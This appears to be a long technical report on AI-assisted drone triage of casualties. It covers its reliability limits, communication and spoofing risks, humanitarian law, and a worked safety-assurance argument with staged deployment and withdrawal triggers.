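Reassessing casualties takes far more time and equipment outdoors. If a drone needs 45 seconds for each person, including the flight to the next one, a round of forty takes 30 minutes. To repeat triage every 15 minutes, as NARU suggests, a service needs two drones constantly in the air and more on the ground with charged batteries. The Kyiv Independent reports that wounded Ukrainian soldiers often wait hours or days for evacuation, and sometimes more than a month. With delays that long, a category assigned on the first evening is almost no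 use for judging the same soldier's condition two days later.

Developers need to measure how long each finding stays useful after the drone records it. They could compare drone readings taken at intervals with a continuous body-worn monitor on patients whose condition is changing, perhaps during ambulance transfers. In tests with actors, any change in condition would be scripted, so the results wouldn't show how quickly findings from real patients go out of date.

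The input also changes from flight to flight. Mohajer-Bastami and colleagues list high wind, heavy rain and extreme temperatures among the conditions that small drones handle badly. ATRACT's team filmed with a DJI Mini 2, a small consumer drone with an ordinary colour camera, and left thermal imaging for later work. The DARPA competition included smoke and darkness, but the published scores don't separate the errors each caused. Light and weather change far more often than a hospital changes its scanners, so tests have to cover the range of conditions in advance.

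### Lost links and false orders

In ATRACT's design, the chest strap sends its readings by radio to the drone, which relays them with its video to a base station. Software there combines the two, and the result must then reach the medic. If each of these three links works 90% of the time and they fail independently, the chain works only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The straps use the 2.4 GHz band, which in a city they would share with Wi-Fi networks and many other devices. Software running on the drone or robot could at least keep collecting and analysing data during an outage.

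If the link to the drone fails, the medic at the cordon has only old findings and no view of the casualty, whereas hospital staff who lose their network still have the patient in the room. The European Defence Agency case study of an armed drone concludes that people must decide beforehand what the machine will do when the link is lost, because nobody can then control it directly. This also applies to a triage drone, for which they must choose whether it keeps filming, hovers or flies back. Once the findings reach a set age, the medic's screen should remove the suggested triage category and show only the time-stamped observations.

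To test whether medics notice that a finding is outdated, testers could cut the link at random moments during an exercise, change the condition of some casualties while it is down, and count how often medics act on the old finding. The DARPA rules made teams work without an internet connection, which is a useful start, but the published results don't include such a count.

An enemy who sends false messages can do more harm than one who breaks the link. Lee and colleagues describe an attacker who imitates a commander's voice and orders the drone to skip a badly injured soldier, or who tells medics that a dangerous area is clear. They recommend cryptographic checks on every command, software to detect faked voices, training, and exercises in which friendly testers play the attacker. They also recommend limits that no order can change, such as a boundary the drone may not cross.

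Cryptographic checks can stop a false order but not jamming, which only has to drown out the signal. Medics who have received a false order may also hesitate over the next genuine one, and that delay may do harm. A test should therefore count the real commands that people reject as well as the false ones they accept. Lee and colleagues' list is a sensible plan, but they had no results to report because ATRACT had not yet reached its testing phase.

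### A machine close to a wounded person

Radar readings and breathing checks worked best at short distances, but flying closer brings the rotors nearer to someone who can't move away. Rotor wash may blow dust into a wound, and a ground robot can fall on a casualty or block the way for a stretcher. A drone in the air may also keep an air ambulance helicopter from landing.

DARPA limits how close its competitors' machines may come to people, and ATRACT's checklist requires a hazard assessment for people near the drone, but neither provides an injury rate. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 approaches causes an injury, a developer would need about 3,000 approaches without any injury. Most of these can be flights near volunteers or instrumented dummies. They should include deliberate failures, such as a stopped motor or a lost position signal, because developers learn little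 from uneventful flights about what happens when something breaks.

### Real casualties, with people doing the judging

Remote assessment of real casualties already takes place in Ukraine. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Comrade Spotted by Drone Reconnaissance* describes a wounded soldier named Dmytro whom a drone crew found in a forest. He didn't know whose drone it was, but he pointed to his tourniquet and a clock to show that time was running out, then held up his military ID. The people watching understood him, and medics later fetched him in an armoured vehicle. His message was medically important because a tourniquet left on too long can lead to the loss of a limb. His gestures would not fit any of the six actions that ATRACT recognises.

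Defence Blog's *Ukrainian drone delivers blood under fire* describes another case. A drone carried blood to a forward position, and a surgeon provided the medical judgement by video link, guiding the wounded man's comrades through the transfusion.

Drones have also begun to carry the wounded. *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield* (Newdick, 2026) reported on 19 October what would be the first such airlift. *Ukrainian hexacopter drone executes world-first aerial medevac* (Szondy, 2026) identifies the aircraft as a 98 kg Ayudag-6 with a sling and winch. A week later, *Ukraine's StarGate Drone Now Evacuating Wounded Soldiers* (Newdick, 2026) covered a purpose-built aircraft said to have made two evacuations in a week, one under electronic attack. If that is accurate, at least one drone can keep flying through some interference, but judging a wound from live video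 needs a much better link than flying home does.

Most ground evacuation robots are cargo carriers that crews also use for the wounded. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that mass adoption of ground robots began only in 2026 (*Wounded warriors can wait months for evacuation*).

None of these accounts describes software that sorts real casualties by urgency. War Room (2025) calls it routine to evaluate patients through drones with video and vital-sign sensors, but this is telemedicine, in which a clinician interprets the data. Tests of automatic assessment have used simulated casualties. In a US Army trial during a 2023 exercise, small drones measured the vital signs of soldiers playing the wounded (Shephard Media, *US Army seeks innovative new battlefield roles for drones*). The European iMEDCAP project, which includes remote triage, has delivered a proof of concept (Jänig, 2026, *Unmanned Autonomous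 Systems in the Context of Medical Evacuation During LSCO*), but a person still has to load and unload the casualties.

An army may be using a triage aid without announcing it. Public accounts would be poor evidence of accuracy anyway, because brigades release videos of successful rescues. To learn how often remote assessment goes wrong, researchers would need records of every flight in a given period, including those that missed a casualty.

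### Rules for the flight and rules for the software

Ordinary drone rules protect people on the ground by keeping aircraft away from them, but a triage drone has to fly close to the casualty. In the EU, a pilot flying without special authorisation must keep the drone in sight, no more than 120 metres up, and away from crowds. A typical camera drone of up to 4 kg (class C2) must also stay 30 metres from people who aren't involved in the flight, or five metres in a low-speed mode. The camera-based pulse test took place at exactly five metres, and the radar worked best at two. Smoke or a street corner would also soon block the pilot's view of the drone.

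A service can get round this by applying for an authorisation based on a risk assessment. EU aviation law also leaves police, firefighting, and search and rescue flights under public authority to national rules, but an ambulance service would have to ask its own regulator whether triage counts. Either way, the service must settle the question before the explosion. Mohajer-Bastami and colleagues describe the existing waivers for humanitarian drones as slow to obtain and inconsistent between countries.

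The EU AI Act, rather than permission to fly a drone, covers the quality of triage advice in civilian use, and it classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk. Article 2 excludes AI systems that developers supply, or users operate, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so an army could use a triage aid on the battlefield without any of the Act's duties on logging, data or human oversight. If a civil ambulance service in the EU adopted the same software, those duties would apply once the high-risk rules take effect.

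A supplier may therefore offer the ambulance service a record of military use but none of the documents that the Act requires. That record could still be useful, but the service would have to check how much of it concerns people unlike its own patients, since soldiers are mostly young and fit, while a crowd at a market includes many children and older people.

Military aids outside the Act depend on each country's own policy. The UK Ministry of Defence has five principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Its policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, turns these into instructions for defence organisations, which must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and make a senior officer responsible for them. The policy was still in draft when Peter Lee presented ATRACT to the ministry's advisers in January 2024. The *MOD AI Ethics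 Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record a discussion of automation bias, poor communications and how to assure the medic and the machine as a team. The ministry published JSP 936 that November. Because it covers all defence AI, it doesn't set an undertriage limit or a minimum keep rate, so each project has to set its own.

### The law on caring for the wounded

The First Geneva Convention of 1949 obliges the parties to a conflict to search for the wounded without delay and to care for them whichever side they are on. Only urgent medical reasons may decide the order of treatment. Lee and colleagues illustrate this rule in their checklist with a badly wounded civilian, who should be treated before an allied soldier with lesser wounds.

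Testers can check whether clothing affects the suggested category by filming the same actor with the same simulated wound in each side's uniform and in civilian clothes. ATRACT's design could also create a bias that nobody programmed, because friendly soldiers would wear chest straps and enemy soldiers and civilians would not. The strap raised accuracy in the published tests, though probably by only one clip. If a larger test confirmed the gain, the aid would assess friendly casualties more accurately than others. Medics would need to see when strap data was missing and check those casualties in person sooner.

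The legal status of the drone itself is less clear. The law protects marked aircraft that carry out only medical transport, but Mohajer-Bastami and colleagues point out that it has no explicit provisions for small drones. Rego, in *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime*, argues that the drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have foreseen them. The 1977 Additional Protocol I is especially ill-suited to triage drones, whose main purpose is to search for the wounded. It forbids medical aircraft to gather intelligence, and it forbids using them for such searches near the front or over enemy-held ground unless the other side has agreed beforehand.

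A camera that shows a medic where the casualties are will also show where the enemy is. Lee and colleagues warn that a medical system loses its protection if people use it for acts harmful to the enemy. One item on their checklist is whether the drone can describe the surroundings without becoming a source of intelligence. They also want the display to show how dangerous the area is, which will be hard to do without providing intelligence. A partial solution is to send the video only to medical staff and keep a log that proves it.

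Legal protection may not help much in practice. In Military Health System's *Beyond the battlefield* (2025), a Ukrainian defence health official describes enemy drones striking civilian ambulances and paramedics. An army might reasonably fear that a marked drone would lead an attacker to the wounded. ATRACT's checklist includes revealing positions among the harms that need a safeguard.

### What ATRACT's ethics framework adds

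Lee and colleagues wrote their framework while engineers were still building the system, because engineers can rarely work out from general principles what to do on a given day. The checklist has eight headings: the ministry's five principles plus beneficence (doing good), justice, and non-maleficence (avoiding harm). A team first marks each heading as complete, partly complete, incomplete or not applicable. It then answers a longer set of questions in writing, which leaves a record for an outside auditor.

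Several checklist items address conditions in the table. The checklist covers electronic interference, damage to the drone and the removal of stored data at the end of the drone's life. It also includes questions about whether the drone is needed and whether flying it would draw more enemy fire. A developer working only from a hospital hazard log could easily miss the risk of drawing fire.

The checklist's main gap is that it has no pass marks. A team could describe its method for finding bias, mark the heading complete and still have an aid that misses half the wounds on dark skin. Lee and colleagues suggest later adding thresholds for time to triage, accuracy by type of wound and the medic's workload. Until those are added, a completed checklist shows that someone considered a problem, but not how well they solved it.

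Even the meaning of success is unsettled. According to the framework, losing five of ten casualties might count as poor performance in a fairly safe place, while saving one of ten under gunfire might count as a success. This standard is fair to medics but dangerous for judging a product, because a supplier could blame any bad result on hard conditions. Comparing the results with those of medics who faced the same conditions without the aid would prevent this.

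An appeal that repeats the triage should also change the camera angle or the sensor, or have someone examine the casualty in person as soon as anyone can get there. If the aid is wrong for 20% of casualties and a second assessment is fully independent of the first, both will be wrong for only 4%. But if the errors come from wounds that the camera can't see from above, a second flight at the same angle will repeat nearly all of them, and the agreement between the two results will be falsely reassuring.

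Two of the framework's requirements also conflict. Lee and colleagues want casualty priority rules that no instruction can override, as a defence against false orders, but their checklist requires that medics can override the system. Both requirements can be met if the fixed rules govern only what the drone does and the medic remains free to treat people in any order. The designers would have to document this division, since a medic under fire has no time to find out which commands the drone will reject.

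### Whether a poor look is better than none

The evidence for remote triage is weak, but holding a drone aid to hospital standards might deny the only available assessment to a soldier whom nobody can reach for two days. Sending a medic is also dangerous when drones attack stretcher bearers. One of ATRACT's stated aims is to shorten the time that medics spend exposed to attack.

The objection has some merit, as an invented example shows. A unit has 100 wounded people, 30 of them severely wounded, and can move 30 people tonight. It chooses at random among those flagged as severe, and moves others only if places remain.

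| How the unit chooses | Severe casualties flagged | Others flagged | Severe casualties moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | – | – | 9 |
| Weak aid | 18 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 14 |
| Medic watching the raw video | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 19 |
| Aid that reports normal signs in people who are bleeding | 6 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 7 |

The weak aid misses 40% of severe casualties, which no hospital would accept, but using it still gets five more of them out than choosing at random would. The last row shows that using an aid can also be worse than having none. This happens when the aid flags severe casualties less often than other casualties, as it might if it filled in failed readings with average values.

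The third row weakens the objection further. Once a drone is overhead, a person can watch its video, as the crew who found Dmytro did, and the software has to improve on what that person can do. It might when there are too many casualties for one person to watch, or when the link can carry a short text report but no video.

A trial could separate the benefit of drone video from the benefit of the AI aid by comparing three groups of medics. The first would plan from the usual radio reports alone, the second would also get raw drone video, and the third would get the same video with the aid's findings and suggestions. Exercises could include all three groups. At real incidents, withholding the video would be hard to justify, but researchers could randomize whether the aid's suggestions appear, as in the Swedish dispatch trial. For every group, they would record how long each severe casualty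 waited for treatment, which casualties were never found, how many living people were marked as dead, and how long medics were exposed to danger.

If the second group did much better than the first and the third did no better than the second, ambulance services and armies should buy the drone and leave out the triage software. If the third group did best only when casualties far outnumbered medics, they should turn on the software's suggestions only then.

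## An assurance argument for a drone triage aid, worked through

An ambulance service that wants to use the aid's suggestions at real incidents has to explain beforehand why that is safe, and under which conditions. An assurance argument does this by splitting one main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each of them. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows, but an indented list shows the same structure. For a drone aid, it might begin like this:

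- Claim: in the stated operating conditions, the medic and the aid together miss fewer than 5% of severely bleeding casualties.
  - The aid finds them. (Evidence: exercises in which the organisers know how many people are hidden.)
  - The aid recognises the bleeding. (Evidence: tests on footage that the developers have never seen.)
  - The medic notices many of the aid's remaining errors. (Evidence: trials with planted errors.)
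  - Outside the operating conditions, the aid stops suggesting categories. (Evidence: exercises with smoke and broken links.)
- Assumption: medics search the whole scene as soon as they can enter.

If the service has too few medics to search everywhere, the assumption is false, and casualties may die unseen even though all the evidence is sound.

### AMLAS and SACE

The University of York publishes two methods for building such arguments. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, cover components that learn from data. For a bleeding detector, the six stages would look like this:

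| AMLAS stage | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide how much of the risk the detector must control and how much the medic controls |
| Requirements | Turn "recognise severe bleeding" into figures for accuracy and for robustness to smoke, darkness and posture |
| Data | Collect footage from the heights and angles at which the drone will fly |
| Learning | Train the detector and tune it on an internal test set |
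| Verification | Have independent testers try it on footage kept from the developers |
| Deployment | Test it inside the complete system and log the errors to expect |

At the end of each stage, the developers fill in a ready-made pattern of claims with their own evidence. This adds up to a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, reports that the process produced 34 separate pieces of safety evidence.

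AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the component as given. If someone asks for a detector that recognises blood on visible skin, the developers could complete all six stages and still have an aid that overlooks blood under a coat. The requirements themselves are checked in the wider safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers that case in eight stages. Developers define where the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, and specify how the system must behave to control them. They then pass requirements down to each part, justify the design, look for failures that the design introduces, plan for operation outside the intended conditions, and verify the result. The July 2026 version mainly revises the verification stage.

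SACE leaves three gaps that matter here. It doesn't define "sufficiently safe", covers only work done before deployment, and doesn't deal specifically with several machines working together, as the Carnegie Mellon drones and ground robots do. Newer work fills in other parts. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) published AMLAS as a journal article, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extended it to software that learns by trial and error, which could include a drone's route planner. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies* also lists the BIG Argument, which brings the separate parts of a safety case together.

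### One hazard and its causes

Under SACE, developers describe a hazard by what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. One hazard for the aid is that, while it surveys an incident, a living casualty is bleeding severely and the aid shows them as non-urgent or does not show them at all. The description leaves out what the software has recorded about the casualty, because a false record is only a possible cause of the hazard. Developers find the causes by comparing the casualty's true state with the recorded one.

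| True state | Recorded state | What the medic sees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | Severe bleeding | Urgent | Safe, if the medic acts |
| Severe bleeding | Severe bleeding, in someone else's record | Non-urgent | Hazard |
| Severe bleeding | No bleeding | Non-urgent | Hazard |
| Severe bleeding | Part of the body not seen | "Not assessed" | Delay, but the medic knows to check |
| Severe bleeding | No person there | Nothing | Hazard |
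| No severe bleeding | Severe bleeding | Urgent | A needless visit that delays others |

Suppose a woman in the market is lying beside an overturned stall with a deep wound in the back of her thigh. The medics at the cordon could miss her for any of these reasons:

- **Not found.** The stall's canopy hides her from the drone.
- **Misread.** The drone films her from the front, and the blood has soaked into dark trousers.
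- **Identity swap.** A man with a sprained ankle is sitting a metre away, and the software files her bleeding under his number.
- **Out of date.** She was pressing on the wound when the drone passed, but has since fainted and let go.
- **Error accepted.** Her card wrongly shows "non-urgent", and the medic doesn't question it.

In the tests of finding and first triage at the 2026 final, DARPA did not let teams revise a report after sending it. This rule keeps scoring simple, but in service the aid must be able to update an out-of-date card, for example by changing a green icon to red.

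### How many casualties the chain misses

These figures are illustrative. Of 100 severely bleeding casualties, the aid finds 90. It classifies 80% of those correctly, which is 72, and shows the other 18 as non-urgent. The medic catches 30% of these errors, or about five, and accepts the rest.

missed = 10% + 90% × 20% × 70% = 22.6%

The medic and the aid together therefore miss more than one severe casualty in five. The next table gives the new total if the developers or trainers improve only one step.

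| Step improved | Ten percentage points better | Half the step's errors removed | Step made perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding (90%) | 14.0% | 18.3% | 14.0% |
| Classifying (80%) | 16.3% | 16.3% | 10.0% |
| Catching errors (30%) | 20.8% | 16.3% | 10.0% |

Each one-point improvement in the share of people found lowers the total miss rate by 0.86 points, compared with 0.63 for classification and 0.18 for the medic's checking. But wrong classifications that the medic accepts cause more than half of the misses, so a perfect classifier would help more than a perfect search. Neither alone would bring the total down to 5%. Because the drone never finds 10% of the people, no improvement to the classifier or display can bring the total below 10%.

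Combining several pictures is an easy way to improve classification. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of frames and takes a majority vote over a series of them. With five frames and independent errors, the vote would be right 94% of the time. But the woman's wound is on the back of her thigh, so the vote helps only if the drone films her from several sides.

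The calculation also leaves out identity swaps and old findings. If these turn 5% of the correct classifications into errors, and the medic again catches 30% of those errors, the total rises by 2.5 percentage points to 25.1%.

The steps can also fail together. Suppose half the casualties are in clear air and half in smoke:

| | Found | Classified correctly | Errors caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
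| Clear air | 98% | 90% | 60% | 6% |
| Smoke | 82% | 68% | 19% | 39% |
| All casualties | 90% | 80% | 30% | 22.6% |

All three get worse in smoke, because smoke that hides a wound from the software also hides it from the medic checking the picture. This aid is close to the 5% limit in clear air and unusable in smoke.

The closest real figures come from the Carnegie Mellon field runs. The robots found 19 of 20 casualties, and Rusiecki and colleagues report that the system was right about severe bleeding for 12 of those 19. If the same rates applied to severely bleeding casualties, and medics caught 30% of the system's errors, about 30% of these casualties would be missed in total. This estimate is rough because the 12 correct answers may include people who weren't bleeding.

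### Compared with searching unaided

The missing definition of "sufficiently safe" is hard to supply. Hawkins and colleagues describe a UK Law Commission consultation that offered three ways to compare self-driving cars with human drivers, none of which won majority support. For a triage aid, the fairest comparison is with what the same medics could do at that moment without it.

| Method | Found | Found casualties judged urgent | Missed |
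|---|---|---|---|
| Aid, checked by a medic | 90% | 86% | 22.6% |
| Medic watching raw video | 90% | 70% | 37% |
| Medics on foot | 98% | 80% | 22% |

The 80% figure for medics on foot is the share of red casualties whom responders sorted correctly in the START studies that Franc and colleagues combined. The other figures are assumptions. On these figures, the aid is about as good as a search on foot. It is therefore worth using while the police hold the medics at the cordon, but it gives no reason to keep them there afterwards.

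Even an aid that helps on average can delay care for the people it misses. Suppose a lone medic enters the market, where ten of the forty casualties are bleeding severely, and needs a minute for each casualty. If the medic visits them in random order, a severe casualty waits 20.5 minutes on average. With an aid that flags eight of the ten, along with six other people, the medic visits those 14 first and reaches the flagged severe casualties after 7.5 minutes on average. The two that the aid missed wait 27.5 minutes on average, seven minutes longer than without the aid. If there are two medics, one should therefore start immediately where the map is empty or green.

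### Requirements and the results that would defeat them

To bring the total under 5%, the service has to divide the allowance between the steps. One division that works is to find 98% of severely bleeding casualties, classify 95% of those correctly, lose no more than 1% of the correct findings to swaps and delay, and have medics catch half of the errors:

missed = 2% + 98% × 5% × 50% + 98% × 95% × 1% × 50% = 4.9%

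These are far stricter than the figures in the worked example, and no published system has met them. The table restates them as requirements, with example limits that a service would have to adjust.

| Requirement | Evidence | Result that defeats the claim | Limit on operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: the aid finds 98% of severely bleeding casualties within ten minutes | Exercises in which outsiders hide a known number of people | More people overlooked than the test plan allows, in total or in any one kind of hiding place | Open ground and partial cover; no claim about people under rubble |
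| Classification: the aid marks 95% of those it finds as urgent | Hidden test footage, then real footage matched to hospital records | Undertriage above 5%, or an answer that follows the background | Only the heights, light and smoke levels tested |
| Identity and age: swaps and delay spoil at most 1% of correct findings | Exercises where people lie close together, move and get worse | More than 1% of findings on the wrong person or past their age limit | Where people lie too close to separate, the map shows a group to examine by hand |
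| Display: medics can find what the sensors did not see within 15 seconds | Timed tests on the phone that medics will carry | More than one medic in ten overlooks a warning such as "back not seen" | A maximum number of casualties per medic |
| Responder: medics catch half of the wrong non-urgent suggestions | Trials with planted errors, with rested and tired medics | Fewer than half caught by either group, or more good suggestions rejected than the plan allows | Trained medics, with no more robots each than in the trial |
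| Lost link: within 30 seconds, the display removes suggested categories | Exercises in which testers cut the link at random | A medic leaves someone waiting because of a category that should have gone | No use where medics can't also receive a voice warning |

The responder figure is based on every wrong suggestion about a severe casualty, and the keep rate only on those where the medic's own first answer was right. A service needs both because a medic whose first answer is rarely right can have a high keep rate and still catch few errors.

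There has to be enough evidence, and it has to be relevant. Showing 98% detection would take 149 severely bleeding casualties with none overlooked, by the same rule that requires 59 severe casualties to support a 5% limit. A single test of the complete chain, from drone to medic, needs fewer people to support the main claim, but if it fails, only the separate tests will show which step to repair.

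The aid's measured error rate also depends on how clinicians decide the "true" categories. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye images in which the same model's errors fell by 30% when specialists settled disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote. If clinicians labelling the drone footage disagree about whether a wound is life-threatening, they should discuss it before anyone counts the aid's errors.

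An aid can respect a limit only if it can detect that it has reached one. A typical drone has no smoke sensor, so the software would have to use a substitute, such as falling contrast in the picture. Hawkins and colleagues advise leaving a margin for imperfect measurements. In their example, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h treats 12 km/h as its limit. They also warn against rapid switching at the boundary. If tests support the aid when visibility is at least 20 metres, it could stop suggesting categories when visibility falls to 25 metres and resume only after visibility has stayed above that for a minute.

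If the link is lost, SACE would let the system continue in a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions for use after a fault. For example, an insulin pump that loses contact with patient records must not change the dose until the link returns or a professional steps in. The triage drone's reduced domain would allow filming and dated observations but no suggested categories. The drone's flight response should depend on its location. DARPA warned teams that a drone trying to fly home from inside a building is likely to crash, and advised them to let small drones land on the spot. The map must then mark the rooms the drone never reached as unsearched.

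### Arguments that confirm what their authors hope

Developers usually write the safety case for their own product, and they want it to succeed. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among researchers' and engineers' criticisms of safety cases. The other criticisms are weak guidance on constructing a good argument, dependence on the surrounding regulatory culture, and poor treatment of uncertainty.

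True statements about the Carnegie Mellon results could easily support different conclusions about the system. A developer could support the claim "the system detects severe bleeding" by writing that the Bayesian network doubled the number of correct answers from six to 12 and supplied an answer for every casualty the robots found. A sceptic could use the same table to write that seven of the 19 answers about severe bleeding were wrong. The requirement for 95% correct classification, set in advance, would settle which account matters.

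That is why the table lists a result that would defeat each claim. The table helps only if someone other than the developer looks for those results. In AMLAS, verification must be independent of development, and the separation should be greater for more dangerous components, up to using different teams or organisations. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a qualified outsider review the list of hazards. They also mark points in the argument where developers must separately justify their confidence, for example that the hazard list is complete. An ambulance service could go further and pay a second team to write a case that the aid is unsafe, using the same data and a few days with the drone.

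None of these remedies removes the bias completely. A reviewer who sees only the developer's footage may miss the same problems the developer missed, and an outside report changes little if nobody has the power to stop the release.

Uncertainty is harder to deal with. If each of the six requirements has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six are true is only 74%, but a reader who sees six well-supported claims may be much more confident than that. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse the causes of such uncertainty and propose combining several extensions to conventional safety methods. They expect this to close only part of the gap with conventional systems. A service should therefore treat the argument as a reason to begin a cautious release and gather further evidence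 from use.

### Release in stages

**Silent use at exercises.** The aid runs silently on live drone video, with its suggestions hidden from the medics. Testers compare its findings with the injuries that the organisers assigned, while separate trials with planted errors measure the medics' performance. Once the aid has met every requirement that exercises can test, the service runs it silently at road crashes, where the blood is real rather than simulated. Nobody should see its suggestions at a real incident until it has also met its requirements in these silent runs.

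Medics at the cordon now see the aid's suggestions and may use them to plan. As soon as they can enter, they examine every casualty by hand, including those with green icons, and search the places where the map is empty. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar trial for eye disease, in which clinicians diagnose patients with the system's advice for six months and can override it. Medics at the cordon can't check the advice as those clinicians can, so the casualties' safety depends on the later examinations, which also reveal how many casualties the aid missed.

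This stage needs data from 181 severely bleeding casualties to support the 5% limit with up to four misses allowed, so it would probably last years even if several services pooled their records.

Once the aid is in wider use, medics may let its suggestions decide whom they visit first, but they still examine everyone. The service adds new conditions one at a time, such as night flights or a second robot per medic, and each starts with silent use. It also keeps checking a sample of casualties against hospital records, because the exercises and earlier incidents cannot show how the aid will perform after the next change of camera.

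The service should fix the triggers for withdrawal before the second stage begins. It turns off the suggestions and keeps the video if any of these happens:

- The medic and the aid together miss seven or more of the first 60 severely bleeding casualties. An aid with a true rate of 5% would trip this about 3% of the time, while the aid in the worked example would trip it 99% of the time.
- The display keeps an old category after losing the link, and a medic relies on it.
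- The aid shows a living casualty as dead.
- Medics stop examining people with green icons, because the service can then no longer count its misses.
- The supplier changes the model, the camera or the flying height. The new version returns to silent use.

One serious miss warrants an immediate investigation, even if the total is still below seven. If the woman beside the stall dies while her icon is green, the service needs to know within days whether the canopy, the dark trousers or the man with the sprained ankle caused the miss, because the same cause may be present at the next incident.
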